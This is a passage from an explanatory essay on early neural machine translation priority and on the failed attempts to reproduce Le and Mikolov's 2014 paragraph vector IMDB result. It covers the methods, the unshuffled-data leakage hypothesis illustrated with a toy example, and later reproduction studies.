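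### The idea in other people's papers

The central idea appeared in print a month later, in Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models* (2013), presented at a conference in Seattle. Their neural network used the source sentence and the preceding words of the translation to estimate the probability of each next word. The 2014 paper uses the same formula. The two Oxford researchers generated the translation with a recurrent language model, citing Mikolov's 2010 paper.

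Their simpler design needs only one addition to the equation for the hidden state in Mikolov's Google talk:

$$s(t) = f\big(U\,w(t) + W\,s(t-1) + c\big)$$

The extra term, *c*, is a vector representing the source sentence. A convolutional network computes it by combining neighbouring words into short phrases and then into longer ones. At every step, *c* influences the choice of the next word. In the 2014 model, by contrast, the decoder receives *v* only once, as its starting state.

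Kalchbrenner and Blunsom also generated translations with a more elaborate version of their model. For each of several short English sentences, they sampled 2,000 French translations word by word and ranked them by probability. The top result for "the patients are not dead" was correct. For "the patient is sick", it was "le patient est insuffisante", which contains a grammatical error and roughly means "the patient is inadequate". This was only a demonstration of a partial system, because they gave the program the length of the correct translation in advance.

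In "Recurrent Continuous Translation Models" (2013), Kalchbrenner and Blunsom trained on about 145,000 sentence pairs, roughly one-eightieth as many as Sutskever and colleagues used. They reported BLEU scores only for re-ranking another system's output, where they roughly matched that system, scoring 21.7 against its 21.8 on the 2012 test set.

Sutskever and colleagues acknowledged that their work was closely related to Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's, but they said that convolutional networks "lose the ordering of the words". That was too dismissive. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's better model must have been using word order, because its perplexity on the 2012 test set rose from 77 to 178 when they scrambled the English sentences in training and testing.

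Cho and colleagues came closer still in June 2014, with one recurrent network as the encoder and another as the decoder. They pointed out that the model could both generate and score translations. But they trained it on short phrases and used it only to score entries in a phrase-based system's table, because they thought generating the phrases would take too much computation. With help from a second neural network, this raised BLEU from 33.30 to 34.64 on the same English-to-French test that Sutskever and colleagues used. Generation took fairly little computation in Sutskever and colleagues' paper, where five combined models scored 33.0 even when the program kept only the single most probable word at each step.

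The textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation* (2017) lists Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's convolutional models alongside sequence-to-sequence models as early steps towards translation by neural networks alone. On the published record, Kalchbrenner and Blunsom have priority for the general idea over both Mikolov and the 2014 sequence-to-sequence paper. Mikolov says he had the idea earlier, before he joined Google in 2012, but none of his known writing from that time confirms it.

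Sutskever, Vinyals and Le could also have got the idea from the Oxford paper rather than from a conversation with Mikolov. The paper showed how to turn Mikolov's language model into a translator, and they knew of it by the time they published their own. But it can't account for anything they learned before October 2013, and Mikolov hasn't said when the conversations took place. If he described his method to Le and Sutskever while they were working on the bilingual paper, they heard about it before they could have read the Oxford paper in the conference proceedings.

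## Attempts to reproduce the paragraph vector result

The paragraph vector result, unlike an office conversation, can be checked, because it came from an experiment on public data. Other researchers, including Mikolov, soon tried to repeat the experiment.

### How a document becomes a vector

Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, wanted to represent every document as a vector of the same length, so that an ordinary classifier could use it. The usual method was to count how often each word occurred, which loses word order and places "powerful" no closer to "strong" than to "Paris". Word2vec had solved the second problem for single words. Le and Mikolov gave each document its own vector and trained it in much the same way.

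Suppose a review contains the phrase "one of my favorite films". The model takes the vectors for "one", "of" and "my" together with the vector for the whole review, joins them end to end into a longer list, *h*, and tries to predict "favorite". It computes a score *y*ᵢ for every word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$y = b + U h, \qquad p(\text{word } i) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

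All documents share the weights *U* and *b*. If "favorite" gets too low a probability, training slightly adjusts the shared weights, the three word vectors and the review's vector before moving to another stretch of text. The vector for "my" is the same in every review, but the review's vector is used only to predict words in that review. It comes to hold information that the neighbouring words don't supply, such as the topic. Le and Mikolov called this version the distributed memory model, or PV-DM.

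Their other version, PV-DBOW ("distributed bag of words"), leaves out the word vectors. It uses only the review's vector to predict words drawn at random from the review. PV-DBOW is simpler and needs less storage, but it ignores word order.

A review that wasn't in the training data has no vector. To make one, the program adjusts a new vector to predict the review's words as well as possible, while the shared weights and word vectors stay fixed. Fitting one new review therefore can't affect the vector of the next.

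Scoring every word in the vocabulary at every step is slow. Hierarchical softmax, one of two common shortcuts, places the words at the ends of a tree's branches, with frequent words nearer the root. The model predicts a word by choosing left or right at each fork, and the word's probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. If "film" lies two forks from the root and the model gives the correct turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the word's probability is 0.3. In a balanced tree, a vocabulary of 100,000 words needs about 17 choices per prediction.

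Negative sampling doesn't compute the word's probability at all. It trains the model to tell the word that occurred from a few words picked at random. For PV-DBOW, with *d* as the document's vector, *u* as the output weights for a word, and *K* random words *r*₁ to *r*_K, training tries to increase this quantity:

$$\log \sigma(u_w \cdot d) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma(-u_{r_k} \cdot d)$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a high score for the real word, *w*, and the other terms reward low scores for the random ones. Le and Mikolov's paper describes hierarchical softmax.

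### The published figure

The IMDB test uses 100,000 film reviews: 25,000 labelled ones for training, another 25,000 for testing and 50,000 without labels. Le and Mikolov trained their vectors on the 75,000 reviews outside the test set. They represented each review with 400 numbers from PV-DM and 400 from PV-DBOW, then trained a neural network with 50 hidden units to predict the label from these numbers. For the test, they fitted vectors to the unseen reviews, keeping everything else fixed, and gave those vectors to the network.

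*Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014) reported an error rate of 7.42% on 25,000 test reviews. The best earlier method, Sida Wang and Christopher Manning's NBSVM, had an error rate of 8.78%, or 340 more misclassified reviews. NBSVM is a linear classifier that weights words and word pairs by how strongly they are associated with each label. PV-DM alone had an error rate of 7.63%.

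The reproduction dispute is about the IMDB figure, but Le and Mikolov also reported gains on two other tests. On single sentences from film reviews, their error rate was 12.2%, against 14.6% for the best earlier method. On a test of whether search-result snippets belonged to the same query, their error rate was 3.82%, against 5.67%.

### Mikolov's second paper on the test

After moving to Facebook, Mikolov returned to the IMDB reviews with Grégoire Mesnil, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Yoshua Bengio. Their 2014 paper, *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, combined three methods, including the paragraph vector. Their version of the paragraph vector alone classified 89.3% of the test reviews correctly, about three points below the published figure. *Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams for Sentiment Classification* (Li, Liu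 and colleagues, 2015) cites 88.73% from the same work, perhaps from a different version.

Mesnil and colleagues tried to close the gap by replacing negative sampling with hierarchical softmax, as Le had suggested. They reported in a footnote that this gave them 92.6%, but "only when the training and test data are not shuffled", and that they considered the result "to be invalid".

By "this result", Mesnil and colleagues may have meant only their own unshuffled 92.6%. But Li and colleagues read the footnote as applying to the published result, and Mesnil and colleagues' comparison supports that reading. They gave Wang and Manning's 91.22% as the state of the art, did not mention the paragraph vector's published 92.58%, and presented the 92.57% from their three combined methods as a new record. If they had accepted the published figure, their combination would only have matched the paragraph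 vector alone.

Mikolov was an author of both papers and had therefore publicly expressed the doubts by the end of 2015 at the latest, when Li and colleagues cited them. That was eight years before his Facebook post about translation, so his objection to the IMDB figure can't have come from that dispute.

Differences in set-up might explain some of the three-point gap. Mesnil and colleagues used a linear classifier, which Le and Mikolov had found less accurate than their small neural network, though they didn't say by how much. In Le and Mikolov's own tests, varying the number of words in the window changed the error rate by up to 0.7 points, and adding the vectors together in PV-DM, instead of joining them end to end, raised it by about 0.4 points. Chance would account for a few tenths of a point on a test of this size. It is hard to reach three points by adding these effects together, and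 none of them explains why the missing accuracy returns when the reviews are left unshuffled.

### How the order of the reviews could reveal their labels

Mesnil and colleagues didn't say why shuffling mattered. The explanation below is an inference from how the method works.

The IMDB reviews come in separate folders for positive and negative, so a program that reads one folder after the other gets thousands of positive reviews in a row, then thousands of negative ones. *doc2vec IMDB*, a demonstration for the open-source text-analysis library gensim, describes these "large clumps" as bad for training and shuffles the reviews.

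Suppose a program trains vectors for the test reviews while the shared weights are still changing. As it processes a long run of positive reviews, the weights shift towards predicting words common in positive reviews. Each review's vector adjusts to the current weights, so it partly reflects the reviews just before it, which nearly always have the same label in an unshuffled file.

A toy example with six test reviews shows the effect. Each review has a clue, a number that summarises its words. To imitate the drift, each review's vector is its own clue plus half the clue of the review before it. The classifier calls a review positive if its vector is above zero. Review B is positive but gloomily worded, and E is negative but cheerfully worded. The shuffled order is D, B, C, F, A, E.

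| Review | True label | Own clue | Vector in file order | Vector when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | positive | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| C | positive | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | negative | −1.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| E | negative | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| F | negative | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The classifier gets B and E wrong when it uses only the clues. It gets all six reviews right in file order, because B follows a positive review and E follows a negative one, but it gets B and E wrong again after shuffling. The perfect score doesn't measure how well the method can judge a review from its text, since a new review wouldn't arrive surrounded by others with the same label.

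Hierarchical softmax might make the drift worse. Every prediction starts at the root of the tree, so every word of every review changes the weights at the same few nodes near the root. Negative sampling spreads the changes over many more words. This explanation is also an inference, but it would fit what Mesnil and colleagues saw when they switched methods.

This explanation is hard to apply to the original experiment. Le and Mikolov wrote that they froze the shared weights before fitting the test reviews, which would prevent the drift from passing from one test review to another. If they did what they described, the order of the test reviews should hardly have mattered. Their program may have differed from the description, or the order may have affected the result in some other way. They may also have reached 92.58% legitimately, with settings that nobody else has found.

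Mesnil and colleagues found one way to get the published number, though Le and Mikolov may have got it another way. Unshuffled data is the most likely explanation on this evidence, because the match is very close and appeared when Mesnil and colleagues followed Le's advice. It would have been an easy mistake to make, since it only requires leaving the files in their original order, and the only symptom is a good score. Mesnil and colleagues called the result invalid but did not accuse anyone of misreporting it.

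In his interview with TU Delft, Mikolov described dishonest reporting in the language-model research of his student days, but he didn't mention Le or the paragraph vector there. Authors rarely released their code or data then, so nobody could check published results. He said some people cheated by choosing weak baselines or tuning their settings on the test set, and a few trained on it. His remedy was to publish code and data. The 2014 paper linked to the word2vec code but not to a program for paragraph vectors, while Mesnil and colleagues released the code for all their experiments.

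### Other attempts to match it

Mikolov also posted experimental paragraph vector code to the word2vec discussion group, and many people who tried to repeat the IMDB experiment started from it. In December 2015, Lau (2015), in *Comparing Mikolov's doc2vec to gensim's doc2vec*, asked gensim's users why Mikolov's program gave sensible results on about 5,000 tweets while gensim gave "pretty much garbage". Gordon Mohr, a gensim developer, replied that Mikolov's command ran a version of PV-DBOW, while Lau had set gensim to run a different model, PV-DM, with the vectors joined end to end. When Lau switched gensim to PV-DBOW, the results looked much better.

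Mohr had added the joined version to gensim because the 2014 paper used it and he hoped it would reproduce the paper's error rate, but it didn't. He said that as far as he knew, nobody who had tried had matched the figure, and that "something is missing or mistaken in the paper's reporting." Gensim's error rate was about 9%, which Lau thought very respectable. That is close to, but not better than, the 8.78% of the best method before 2014.

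Even that comparison makes the paragraph vector look slightly better than it should. Gensim's demonstration trains its vectors on all 100,000 reviews, including the test reviews without their labels, whereas Le and Mikolov said they had kept the test reviews out. Chen (2017), in *Efficient Vector Representation for Documents through Corruption*, measured the effect by training several methods with and without the test reviews, using code adapted from Mikolov's. All the methods that learned vectors did better when the test reviews were included. Training on unlabelled test reviews is legitimate if the researcher discloses it, but it makes the task easier.

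A comparison table in *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017), however, credits Hong and Fang with 94.5% from paragraph vectors in 2015, two points above the disputed figure. The table gives only accuracies, so it doesn't show whether Hong and Fang shuffled the reviews or kept the test set separate. Without that information, the second-hand number is weak evidence against the failures that Mesnil and colleagues and Mohr described in more detail. The same table lists Le and Mikolov's result as 92.7% without a warning, although the footnote calling it invalid had been public for at least a year.

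| Test of vectors on the IMDB reviews | Correct |
|---|---|
| Le and Mikolov, as published | 92.58% |
| Mesnil and colleagues, hierarchical softmax, not shuffled | 92.6% |
| Mesnil and colleagues, the figure they stood by | 89.3% |
| Gensim, as described by Lau | about 91% |
| Li and colleagues, predicting single words | 89.60% |
| Li and colleagues, predicting sequences of up to three words | 92.14% |

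Li and colleagues' figures come from their own modification of the method. Le and Mikolov had written that PV-DM was consistently better than PV-DBOW, but Li and colleagues argued that PV-DBOW should work better, because in PV-DM the neighbouring words can be enough to predict the next word. If "one of my" already predicts "favorite", the review's vector learns little. Their evidence was thin, since they compared their own PV-DBOW model with Mesnil and colleagues' 88.73% and didn't run PV-DM themselves. But Lau and Baldwin (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation*, also found PV-DBOW better, on different tasks, so the ranking of the two versions is another 2014 finding that didn't hold up well.

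Another inflated score on the same reviews came in 2019, when Thongtan and Phienthrakul reported 97.42% from a different kind of document vector combined with counts of word sequences. This was the best result on the IMDB test, ahead of much larger language models. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (2022) traced it to an error in the evaluation and corrected it to 93.68%. The programming mistake was not the one suspected in the paragraph vector experiment, but it too depended on files sorted by label and let the test labels influence the score. The case doesn't prove anything about Le and Mikolov's experiment, but it shows that the order of these files can add several points to a result and that the error can go uncorrected for three years.

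### Whether the method is useful

Mesnil and colleagues rejected the paragraph vector's reported 92.6% accuracy but still found the method useful in their combined system. Adding it to an improved NBSVM raised accuracy from 91.87% to 92.39%, so it captured information that word counts missed. Li and colleagues then changed PV-DBOW to predict short sequences of words as well as single words. Their accuracy averaged 92.14% over five runs, which is better than NBSVM and within half a point of the disputed figure.

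In *Document embedding with paragraph vectors* (2014), Dai, Olah and Le called the film-review demonstration "encouraging" but "rather narrow". They checked whether the vectors could be used to identify similar documents, in separate tests on Wikipedia articles and scientific preprints. Paragraph vectors did significantly better than the other methods they tried, including latent Dirichlet allocation, a popular way of describing documents as mixtures of topics. Lau and Baldwin, who unlike Le had no stake in the outcome, also came to a favourable view. They acknowledged that others, including Mikolov, had struggled to reproduce the original results, then compared the method with two simple baselines and two leading alternatives on two tasks. It performed reliably when trained on large outside collections of text, and starting from ready-made word vectors improved it further.

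### Who ran the experiment

The 2014 paper doesn't say whether Le or Mikolov ran the IMDB experiment. Both gave Google addresses. Le's name comes first, which usually means he did most of the work, but it doesn't show who produced the IMDB result.

Some later evidence suggests that Le ran the original experiment. When Mikolov and his new colleagues couldn't reach the published figure, they followed Le's advice about a basic setting that the paper describes. The code Mikolov posted also differs from the published experiment. Its example command turns hierarchical softmax off and negative sampling on, and Mohr noted that the code could only average vectors, not join them end to end. If Mikolov had run the experiment himself, he would probably have known the settings and started from them. But he had left Google by then and may not have been able to take the original program with him. In that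 case, he would have been rebuilding it from memory no matter who had run the experiment.

Le doesn't appear to have answered the footnote in public. The closest he came was his suggestion to use hierarchical softmax, which he made before Mesnil and colleagues reached their conclusion. It shows that he was willing to help them repeat the experiment, but not whether he knew that the order of the reviews affected the result.
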